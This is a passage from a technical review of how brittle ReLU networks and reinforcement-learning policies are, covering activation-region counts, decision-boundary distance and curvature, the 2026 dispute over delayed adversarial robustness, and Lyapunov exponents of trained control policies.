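| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions rose as the number of points to memorise grew from 200 to 500, then fell steeply. With 10,000 points, the network did not form a useful decision boundary. With 5,000 points, changing the initial weights or the training algorithm raised the count to 579 or 962, still below the starting level. A similar network with three inputs also ended with fewer regions when it had more points to memorise, but the fall was milder, from about 12,200 regions with 10,000 points to 6,200 with 100,000.

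Training left much of the networks' theoretical capacity unused. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to fit piecewise linear functions of one variable. A network needs at least 2 units in theory to fit a function with four pieces, but the smallest one that did so reliably had 108. No network they tried, with up to 192 units, managed 24 pieces.

These are tiny networks on artificial data, and few real tasks have random labels. Still, the results show why we should not treat a low region count as a sign of safety. A network that has learned nothing can also be hard to disturb, because it gives almost the same output everywhere.

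Region counts also depend on the training objective. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. They counted regions in a two-dimensional slice through three images. On handwritten digits, the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy, while a network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy.

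The number of regions predicted accuracy poorly across the seven methods Muthivhi and van Zyl tested. Two self-supervised methods, SimSiam and BYOL, had almost the same number of regions on the digits, but their accuracies were 79% and 68%. On pictures of clothing, a network trained with labels and a different objective had about half as many regions as the ordinary classifier and was slightly more accurate. Muthivhi and van Zyl consider fewer regions desirable and cite Croce and colleagues for a link with robustness, but they did not test robustness.

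The count was more useful as a sign that training was failing. Self-supervised networks can collapse, giving nearly the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused this by removing the part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. By step 150, only about 5% of the original regions remained in the slice. The usual indicator, the spread of the network's outputs, did not begin to decline steadily until step 400. A sudden fall in region transitions might likewise show that a policy is losing its ability to distinguish states, though nobody seems to have tested this in reinforcement learning.

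### Measuring the decision boundary directly

The studies described so far measure hidden regions or slopes, so the position of the decision boundary has to be inferred. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) located it directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. The search is approximate, so the true boundary may be slightly closer to the images than they report.

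One study compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training includes images altered to cause errors. The ordinary network classified 95% of unaltered images correctly, but only 2% when an attacker could make a change of length 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, and 80% under the same attack. The training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

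Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary was close in many directions. As they added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and random mixtures of these directions usually reached it not much further away. This contradicts the idea that adversarial images are isolated points or lie on thin spikes of the boundary. If policies have similar boundaries, many different disturbances could change the action.

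Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, which describes how quickly the decision boundary bends. Where the curvature in a given direction is κ, the boundary bends like a circle of radius 1/κ. Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, especially near the adversarial images, and they reported that curvature correlated positively with vulnerability to attack.

The evidence for this correlation is fairly narrow. The main curvature analysis covers 50 images and one architecture, with a smaller check on a second architecture and further tests on handwritten digits. The analysis mostly compares two training methods, and adversarial training both flattened the boundary and moved it further away. The results therefore cannot show whether flattening the boundary without changing its distance would make a network more robust.

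The method is also difficult to apply to ReLU policies. Curvature depends on second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with ELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, for this part of the study. In a ReLU network, the curvature is zero within each region, and all the bending happens at corners on region boundaries. In the cart example with two actions, the decision boundary turns by about 27 degrees where it crosses v = 0. If we add the fourth unit with an output weight of 0.001, the decision boundary also turns at x = 0.5, but only by about 0.02 degrees. A version of curvature for ReLU policies could add up these angles, which would give little weight to the many region boundaries where the slope hardly changes.

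### Which measure has the best record

For discrete choices, the distance to the decision boundary is the strongest candidate measure, because it is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the choice. Its main drawback is the computation it requires. Alexandr and colleagues point out that finding the nearest piece of the boundary is easy within one region of a ReLU network, but the difficulty of the full problem depends on how many regions are relevant and how the pieces fit together. Paiton and colleagues used an approximate search to avoid the full problem, but they still had to solve an optimisation problem for every direction around every image.

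Slope has the best record among the measures that take little computation. It tracked generalisation across thousands of networks. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) penalised slope during training, which made the networks harder to attack. They also used the slope of the network's error to detect deliberately altered images.

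Slope works better when combined with the preferred class's lead over its rivals, as in the lemma of Croce and colleagues. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the same ratio of lead to slope to guarantee predictions when the scores are affine. The slope changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured show how misleading this ratio can be outside the current region of a ReLU network.

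Absolute deviation, which measures change of slope, distinguished networks that had memorised random labels from other networks much more reliably than region density did, but it needs testing against adversarial attacks. Curvature has been compared directly with vulnerability, but only on a few networks. The number of regions has the weakest record. It fell under robust training, but also when learning failed, and under label noise it rose in one architecture and fell in another. It may still be useful for comparing snapshots of a single network, where size and architecture stay the same. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses distances to region boundaries to study region migration, the reported movement of these boundaries away from the training data late in training.

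The Jacobian is the best-supported choice for a policy with continuous actions, which usually has no decision boundary. It measures how a small change in the input immediately changes the action, but the effect on reward also depends on how the environment responds and how the policy acts afterward.

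## The dispute over regions that gather at the decision boundary

Humayun and colleagues trained classifiers for much longer than usual and found that region boundaries eventually moved away from the data and gathered at the decision boundary. Around the same time, the networks began to resist adversarial attacks. This is almost the opposite of the simple hypothesis that brittle policies fail where regions are dense, especially near a decision boundary. Two papers from late 2026 give conflicting explanations of these results. One traces the movement to a few very large activations, and the other attributes most of the apparent robustness to weak attacks and unstable training.

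### Robustness that arrives late

Some networks classify all their training data correctly but do badly on new data, then suddenly improve on it after much more training. Researchers call this grokking. Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack alters them.

Their main example is a four-layer ReLU network, 200 units wide, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. They also trained convolutional networks on small photographs, including ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and a small language model on Shakespeare. They attacked the image networks with PGD, which changed each pixel by at most ε in steps of 0.0156, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They tried six values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20 and ran the attack for 100 steps on digits and 10 on other data.

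The digit network's adversarial accuracy began to climb after about 10,000 steps, long after its ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. ResNet18 began to improve at about the same point, and by 200,000 steps it classified attacked images almost as well as unaltered ones. This is surprising because the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Paiton and colleagues tested was only 2% accurate under attack.

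Local complexity, here the number of units that switch within a small frame around an input, went through three phases:

- In the first descent, it fell from its starting level. This phase was missing when the researchers made the initial weights eight times larger.
- In the ascent, it rose around training and test images, generally until the network fitted all its training data.
- In the second descent, it fell again. Humayun and colleagues call this phase region migration, and they report that it always began before the late gain in robustness.

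Local complexity also fell around randomly chosen points during the second descent, so the researchers could not tell from the sampled counts where the region boundaries had gone. They used SplineCam to draw the exact regions in two-dimensional slices of a digit classifier that had started with enlarged weights. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Regions were about three times as dense near the decision boundary, and the network was steepest there.

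This pattern makes sense for a classifier, because its scores have to change somewhere between two classes. If they hardly change around the images, they must change in between. A classifier can therefore be robust and still have a dense, steep band at the decision boundary, as long as the images lie well away from the band. An input inside the band would still be easy to push across the boundary.

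But low local complexity around an image does not guarantee robustness on the scale of these attacks. The frame usually had a radius of 0.005. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.06 moves the image 1.68, more than 300 times that radius. Humayun and colleagues found similar trends with larger frames, but the count still covers only part of the space that the attack can search.

They could not explain why the migration happens so late. The migration also depended on the training set-up. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs using averages over a batch of data, removed or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. When they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising. All their experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's update to its recent gradients, and this choice became central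 to the later dispute.

### A few very large activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues propose a mechanism for region migration. Massive activations are a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry these values from layer to layer.

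One large input value can keep units from switching. Suppose a unit receives two numbers, p and m, and switches where p + m = 1. The distance to that boundary is |p + m − 1|/√2. With p = 0.5, the distance is about 0.07 when m = 0.6 but about 70 when m = 100. At m = 100, a modest change in p can't switch the unit. If every unit in the layer gives m enough weight, none switches and the layer acts as a single affine map.

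Fahradyan and colleagues calculate how large the activation must be to keep every boundary beyond a chosen distance. Their proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, and assumes that the large activation outweighs all the others at every layer and that each unit gives it substantial weight.

The guarantee starts after the large activation has been computed, so it doesn't cover the layers that produce it. If an earlier layer computes m as 200 times an input x, then x = 0.5 gives m = 100. Reducing x by 0.5 is enough to reach the boundary, even though the distance in the hidden layer is 70. The proof also concerns regions and doesn't establish robustness, since a large region can still have a steep affine rule.

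The researchers used AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD alone. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four different attacks, so a network that withstands one may still fail against another. Humayun and colleagues had also reported that robustness to AutoAttack rose late in training, but relied mainly on PGD.

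Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations, falling local complexity and rising adversarial accuracy appeared together in every kind of network they studied. The networks included a fully connected digit classifier, ResNet18, several language models and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the language models, the adversarial attack altered the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text.

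They then zeroed the largest activations in three trained networks and compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
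| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
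| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

In the digit classifier, removing the dominant activation from the last layer's input raised the number of regions in one slice from 3,083 to 4,558. This is fairly good evidence that large activations keep region boundaries away from the data.

The evidence that these activations cause robustness is weaker, because zeroing them also damages the network. Accuracy without any attack fell by 12.5 percentage points in ViT Tiny and by more than half in the Shakespeare model. This damage may shrink the margin between the chosen class and the others, which would make predictions easier to change regardless of the number of nearby boundaries. The random control does not rule this out, since removing a few ordinary activations barely affects the network. A fairer control would remove enough ordinary activations to cause the same loss of accuracy.

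### Failures of the attack and the optimiser

van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the late gain in the digit network using PGD with ε = 0.06. A more thorough version of AutoAttack, called AutoAttack+, left much less adversarial accuracy. They attribute the difference mainly to two side effects of very long training.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, it can reduce this loss further by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes no prediction. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that this growth dominates late training without regularisation and eventually causes rounding errors in the softmax,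 which they call softmax collapse.

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the errors begin when the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by about 16. The correct class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, and its part of the gradient becomes zero. At a lead of around 100, the probabilities of the other classes also round to zero and the whole gradient vanishes. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it no longer has a direction to move in.

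Scaling up the scores can hide the weakness of the two-action cart policy in the same way. At (0.5, 0.9), "right" leads by 0.05, and a move of 0.045 changes the action. Multiplying both scores by 10,000 raises the lead to 500 without moving any decision boundary. A PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss would then get a gradient of zero, which would make the policy look robust, but the same move of 0.045 would still change the action.

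Croce and Hein had demonstrated this problem in 2020 on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Van den Beemt and colleagues use a similar remedy, ScaledPGD. Before computing the loss, it shrinks the scores until they differ by at most 20.

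The other side effect comes from Adam, which changes each weight by

γm/(√v + δ)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, γ is the learning rate, and δ is a small constant. With the usual values, γ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of one millionth still produces a step of almost 0.001, because m and √v shrink together. These steps can be far too large for a network that has almost finished learning. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to about 0.00001. Another remedy is AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that uses the largest value v has reached so far in place of v, so that the steps get smaller as the gradients do.

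Van den Beemt and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one part of the training at a time. They first trained digit networks for ten million steps on mean squared error, a loss without a softmax. With ordinary Adam, the loss became unstable, accuracy fell, and the late robustness to PGD appeared. With a larger δ or AMSGrad, the loss was stable and the late robustness did not appear.

They then trained digit networks on cross-entropy for one million steps. With 32-bit arithmetic, the loss was unstable, and the networks appeared highly robust under PGD but far less so under ScaledPGD. With 64-bit arithmetic, training was stable and delayed robustness did not appear. They replicated these results with different initial weights and samples of digits. Changing the optimiser does not prevent softmax collapse. When they trained with plain gradient descent on cross-entropy, resistance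 to PGD still rose as rounding errors accumulated.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, explain how the two side effects can combine. When rounding removes the correct class's part of the gradient but leaves the parts for the other classes, the parts no longer cancel out. The last layer's weights and the activations that feed it then drift in opposite directions and grow. Eventually the lead of some training examples falls below the threshold and their missing gradient returns. Adam, which has adapted to tiny gradients, then makes an update about 40 times larger than before, and the loss jumps. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these jumps.

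Van den Beemt and colleagues found that the stronger attacks reduced ResNet18's adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, whichever loss or optimiser they used. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the misleading PGD result. They attribute this to residual connections, which can make a network's scores grow too fast for even 64-bit arithmetic to handle.

The small digit networks that had gone through unstable training kept some robustness even under the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that still better attacks might remove it, or that the jumps in the loss moved these networks to simpler solutions that are slightly more robust. Formal verification, which proves that no disturbance of a given size can change a prediction, could distinguish between these possibilities.

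### Comparing the two accounts

The two 2026 papers seem to contradict each other, but they did not run the same test.

| | Fahradyan and colleagues | van den Beemt and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger attack | AutoAttack with 10 steps and 5 restarts | AutoAttack+ with standard settings, and ScaledPGD |
| ε for digits | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ε for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 0.06 |
| Digit network | Fully connected, with residual connections | Fully connected |
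| Other networks | ResNet18, vision transformers, language models | ResNet18 |
| Loss | Mean squared error for digits, cross-entropy for the rest | Both losses, for digits and for ResNet18 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam, AMSGrad and, for digits, plain gradient descent |

The size of the disturbance could account for much of the disagreement, because a network could resist a small change and fail completely against a larger one. For ResNet18, van den Beemt and colleagues allowed changes of 0.06, which is 24 times the 0.0025 allowed in the conflicting study. Digital images usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, the smaller change is less than one step and the larger is about 15.

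Some of the robustness Fahradyan and colleagues measured may also come from an attack that stopped too early, since they used 10 steps and Croce and Hein's standard AutoAttack uses 100. Softmax collapse is a less likely explanation for their results, because one part of AutoAttack uses a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

The papers conflict more directly on modern architectures. Van den Beemt and colleagues expect networks with both residual connections and normalisation to show no delayed robustness against strong attacks. The vision transformers and language models that Fahradyan and colleagues tested have both, and they became more robust, though only to small disturbances. Testing the same trained networks with full AutoAttack at several values of ε would show how far this robustness extends.

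Numerical errors might also produce some of the large activations, since the drift that Liu and colleagues describe inflates activations in the last hidden layer. This would connect the two accounts, but it can't explain all the results. The digit classifier in the massive-activations study used mean squared error, so its loss had no softmax that could collapse. Liu and colleagues found no loss jumps in ResNet18, and in a language model, 64-bit arithmetic raised the average score from 183 to 498. Training the networks from the massive-activations study with AMSGrad or a 64-bit loss would test the connection.

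Long training can also have a real benefit. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, once a network fits its training data, a close approximation to its normalised margin never decreases. The normalised margin is the smallest lead of any correct class over its rivals, divided by the size of the weights raised to a power that depends on the depth, so larger scores alone do not raise it. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, a larger normalised margin also raises a lower bound on the distance from the training data to the decision boundary. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes idealised training in infinitely small steps; it covers ordinary gradient descent, with a small enough learning rate, only for smooth networks. In the stable runs of van den Beemt and colleagues, any such benefit was too small to produce delayed robustness.

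Neither paper shows that concentrating regions around the decision boundary makes a network robust. Fahradyan and colleagues have reasonable evidence that large activations clear boundaries away from the data. Van den Beemt and colleagues have strong evidence that PGD greatly exaggerated the robustness of the networks they tested. It is therefore too early to treat a high density of regions near the decision boundary as a sign of safety, but these results don't support treating it as a sign of brittleness either.

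### Dead units and sparse regions in policies

Van den Beemt and colleagues also counted dead units, which they define as units whose output is zero for every training example. In the unstable digit networks, dead units accumulated as local complexity around the training data fell. Neither change occurred in the stable networks.

Dead units probably contributed to the low counts, since a unit that is off throughout the neighbourhood of an example adds nothing to the local complexity there. But they may not have started the decline, because local complexity began to drop before the number of dead units rose sharply. The strict definition of a dead unit may explain this delay, since a unit that is off for all but a few examples already lowers the average count but is not yet classed as dead. Dead units alone also can't explain the dense band that Humayun and colleagues drew with SplineCam,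 because that band requires units that still switch near the decision boundary.

Low region density near the states a policy visits therefore has at least two possible causes. Training may have moved the boundaries elsewhere, or many of the units may have stopped activating. In the cart policy, suppose training lowers the sum unit's bias from −2 to −20, so that the unit stays off throughout the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1). The number of transitions falls from 2 to 1, and the density halves from 2/9 to 1/9. The rule around (0.5, 0.9) has not changed, so a move of 0.045 still switches the action there, and the policy is no more robust at that state than before. Patel and Montúfar's bound cannot rule this out, because it limits only the average steepness.

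Inactive units are common in reinforcement learning. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that they accumulate during training in agents that learn by estimating the value of actions, while their number stays low in ordinary supervised learning. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same accumulation in the policy and value networks of PPO agents that adjust video quality as internet speeds change. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether inactive units cause agents to lose the ability to learn or are only a symptom of that loss.

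In Cohan and colleagues' robot experiments, the number of transitions along the final trajectories rose during training, so dying units can't have dominated the counts there. But those PPO runs lasted only two million time steps. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard PPO policy for keeping an aerial robot hovering in wind broke down after 10 million steps. In a run that long, falling density could indicate failure rather than growing robustness.

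Counting the units that are off at every visited state would reveal part of the problem. But a deeper unit that is off at two successive states can still switch on and off between them, so the line sweep should also record which units switch.

Researchers could also compare two snapshots using only the units that are still active in the later one. If the density around the same states falls for these units too, dead units can't be the whole explanation. For policies with discrete actions, researchers could also measure density both near the decision boundary and further away. Region migration should widen the gap between the two densities, while units that have stopped switching everywhere would lower both.

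## How small disturbances grow along a trajectory

Because a policy's action changes the next state, a small error may die out over the next few steps, or it may grow until the robot falls over. The outcome depends on both the policy and the environment, so we can't tell how brittle a policy is from its regions or slopes alone.

### One Jacobian per step

Suppose action a takes the environment from state s to F(s, a), and the policy π always gives the same action in the same state. Each state then leads to exactly one next state, F(s, π(s)). Engineers call this combination of policy and environment the closed loop.

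Now run two copies of the agent from slightly different states, and let δ_t be the difference between them at step t. While the difference is small,

δ_(t+1) = J_t δ_t, with J_t = E_t + G_t A_t

E_t describes how the next state depends on the current one if the action stays the same. G_t describes how the next state depends on the action, and A_t is the policy's own Jacobian. After T steps,

δ_T = J_(T−1) … J_1 J_0 δ_0

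so the growth of an error is a product of closed-loop Jacobians, one per step.

For a ReLU policy, A_t is the slope of the affine rule in the region that contains the state. If the environment is linear, E and G never change, so the region alone determines J_t. The linear system and its ReLU controller together are piecewise affine, and their rule changes where the controller's does. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) uses the continuous-time version of this fact. In the linear case, the product is exact as long as both copies are in the same region at every step. In a nonlinear environment, E_t and G_t vary from state to state, so J_t can also change within a region.

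### A path with no crossings where errors grow

Take a system with one state variable, x, and the next state

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without any control, errors grow by 20% at each step. The policy has two hidden units:

u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(x − 1)

| Region | Action | Next state | Factor by which an error changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x < 0 | 0 | 1.2x | 1.2 |
| 0 < x < 1 | −0.7x | 0.5x | 0.5 |
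| x > 1 | −0.7 | 1.2x − 0.7 | 1.2 |

From x = 2, the state goes through 1.7, 1.34, 0.908 and 0.454 to 0.227. Three of the five steps start above 1 and two start below it, so an error changes by a factor of 1.2³ × 0.5² = 0.432. A second copy that starts at 2.01 ends 0.00432 away from the first.

From x = 4, the state rises to 4.74 in five steps and stays in the region above 1. Over those steps, an error grows by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. This path has no region transitions and a density of zero, whereas the path on which errors shrink has one transition and a density of 0.28.

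The time spent in each region also affects how much an error grows. From x = 3, the state again crosses only the boundary at x = 1, but takes nine steps to get there. By then an error has grown to 5.16 times its original size, and it takes three more steps for the error to become smaller than it was at the start.

A small disturbance matters most at x = 3.5, which is 2.5 away from the nearest region boundary. An agent that starts exactly there stays there, but one that starts slightly to either side moves away. An agent that starts at 3.49 eventually returns towards zero, while one that starts at 3.51 diverges. After 30 steps they are at about 1.13 and 5.87.

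The boundary at x = 0, however, is dangerous. Errors halve at each step to its right, but to its left the policy applies no force and the state diverges in the negative direction. The product of the Jacobians along a path makes an agent approaching zero from above look very stable, but it describes only disturbances too small to reach a boundary. A push that carries the agent slightly below zero is enough to make the state diverge. Adding a third unit, with the term 0.7·ReLU(−x), fixes this by extending the rule −0.7x to negative states. The unit creates no new regions because it switches at x = 0, which was already a region boundary.

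### When the order of the regions matters

With several state variables, an error has a direction as well as a size. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes the same product of Jacobians for iterated systems in general, and gives the rule that the product is well behaved when every eigenvalue of each Jacobian has magnitude less than 1. This rule is reliable if the Jacobian stays the same, but can fail when the agent moves between regions.

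Suppose the state consists of x and v, and a trajectory alternates between two regions, switching at each step. In the first region, each step turns an error in v into an error twice as large in x, and an error in x into one a tenth as large in v. The second region does the same with x and v swapped. If the agent stayed in either region, every error would shrink to a fifth of its size in two steps. Because it alternates, an error in v on entering the first region grows fourfold every two steps.

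Region transitions can therefore contribute to brittleness. This could happen, for example, in a walking robot that repeats the same sequence of regions. But the effect depends on the particular pair of rules, and alternating between two regions with nearly the same slope would be harmless.

This growth also explains a common failure of imitation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes problems where a clone copies its expert closely in the states the expert visits but makes exponentially larger errors along its own trajectories. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs such a problem and traces the errors to one entry of the closed-loop Jacobian that exceeds 1 in magnitude. The proof uses a growth factor of 1.05^(H−2) over H steps, or about 119 for 100 steps, up to a ceiling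 that depends on the size of the error. Having few regions, as the HalfCheetah clones described earlier do, does not by itself prevent this growth.

### Errors in the state and errors in the observation

A push changes the state itself, whereas a faulty sensor changes only the observation the policy receives. If the observation is wrong by η at one step, the action changes by A_t η and the next state by G_t A_t η. This error in the state then grows or shrinks just as one caused by a push would.

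The two kinds of disturbance can have very different effects in the same place. The example policy is flat above x = 1, so a sensor error there has no effect as long as the reading stays above 1. The displacement from a push, however, grows by 20% at each step.

A flatter policy isn't necessarily safer against sensor errors either. Suppose the policy near zero is −kx on both sides, and the sensor always reads too high by η. With k = 0.7, the state settles at −1.4η. With k = 0.3, each wrong reading has less than half the effect on the action, but the state settles at −3η. The closed loop corrects errors so slowly that they accumulate.

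### Measuring growth with Lyapunov exponents

The Lyapunov exponent expresses error growth as an average rate per step:

λ = (1/T) ln(‖δ_T‖ / ‖δ_0‖)

In the worked example, λ is about −0.17 for the path from x = 2 and +0.18 for the path from x = 4. A system with several state variables has one exponent for each direction of stretching, and the largest describes the fastest growth. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the system's dynamics, damping, degree of actuation and control policy as factors that affect this largest exponent over a finite time.

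Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents of trained policies on seven simulated tasks. One task used a point mass, two used a pole on a cart, three used a two-legged walker, and one used a running cheetah. They trained the policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on predicted trajectories. They used three random seeds for each combination of task and algorithm.

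To estimate the exponents, they disturbed the state by 10⁻⁴ in as many directions as it had variables and followed the disturbances for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps, they reset the disturbances to a small size and made them perpendicular to one another again, so that they wouldn't all line up with the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the estimates over 20 starting states.

Young and Pugeault call a closed loop chaotic if its largest exponent is positive but the sum of all its exponents is negative. Nearby trajectories then separate exponentially but stay within a limited part of the state space. By this definition, 15 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and task were chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos on the walker and cheetah tasks. On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 were stable and Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic.

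In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different trajectory after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied significantly. But chaotic movement doesn't always reduce reward. Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards, which was positive for all three algorithms on the walker and cheetah tasks but negative on the simpler tasks. Dreamer V3's cart and pole moved unpredictably but stayed in high-reward states, so the policy was chaotic but not brittle in our sense.

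The researchers argue that the policies cause the chaos, because the largest exponent was zero when the agent took no action. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a walker that applies no force falls over and lies still, so its exponent describes a robot on the ground. An upright body can be unstable by itself, and a policy that keeps it upright has to constantly counteract that instability.

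### What the regulariser changed

Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3. At each update, Dreamer's world model predicts three possible futures, and the penalty grows with the differences between them. This trains the policy toward actions with more predictable consequences.

| Task | Largest exponent, without → with the penalty | Reward, without → with the penalty | Effect on reward when observations are noisy |
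| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 870 → 881 | not reported |
| Cartpole balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 979 → 971 | improved |
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 781 → 866 | improved |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 973 → 962 | similar |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 949 → 951 | improved |
| Walker run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 646 → 698 | improved |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 738 → 675 | similar |

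The penalty lowered the exponent on six of seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. The largest reduction was on the standing walker, where the time for an error to double rose from about 4 steps to about 11, but that policy earned no more reward under noise than before. On the cartpole swing-up, the exponent rose, yet the reward under noise improved. Changes in the exponent may not have matched changes in reward because the exponent describes a single tiny disturbance, whereas the noise was sometimes large and affected every observation.

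These results establish that a policy can be extremely sensitive without region boundaries or decision boundaries. The actions were continuous, so there were no decision boundaries, and the networks used tanh or SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), so there were no activation regions. Dense regions therefore can't be necessary for brittleness. The results provide no information about either kind of boundary near the visited states.

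### Discrete actions and useful divergence

With discrete actions, the action is constant between decision boundaries, so A_t is zero and only the environment stretches or shrinks an error. If the two copies end up on opposite sides of a decision boundary, they take different actions, and the difference between them jumps by an amount that doesn't depend on how small it was before.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate Lyapunov exponents over a fixed number of steps for agents that move around a grid using policy networks with three hidden layers of ReLU units. For each starting cell, they compare where the agent ends up with where it would have ended up from the neighbouring cells.

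High exponents next to an obstacle can reflect successful avoidance. If one agent passes the obstacle on the left and its neighbour passes on the right, their paths separate quickly, but both are safe. Whether strong divergence is harmful therefore depends on where the two paths lead.

Nasir and Zenati also prove that if the exponent is at most σ throughout a convex set of states, an initial error in that set grows by a factor of at most e^(σT) in T steps. The proof assumes that the closed loop is smooth. This assumption fails wherever the preferred action changes abruptly, so the bound doesn't cover two states on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

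### One disturbance that works in many states

The clearest evidence about decision boundaries near visited states comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) looked for high-sensitivity directions, in which a small shift of every observation greatly reduces the total reward, even though a shift of the same size in a random direction has little effect.

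Korkmaz chose a random state from one episode and searched for a minimal change that made the agent choose a different action. Korkmaz then scaled this change to a fixed small size and added it to every observation in another episode. The table gives the resulting loss of reward, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. The search method favours changes to only a few pixels.

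| Game | New change calculated for every state | One change from the same game | One change from another game | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

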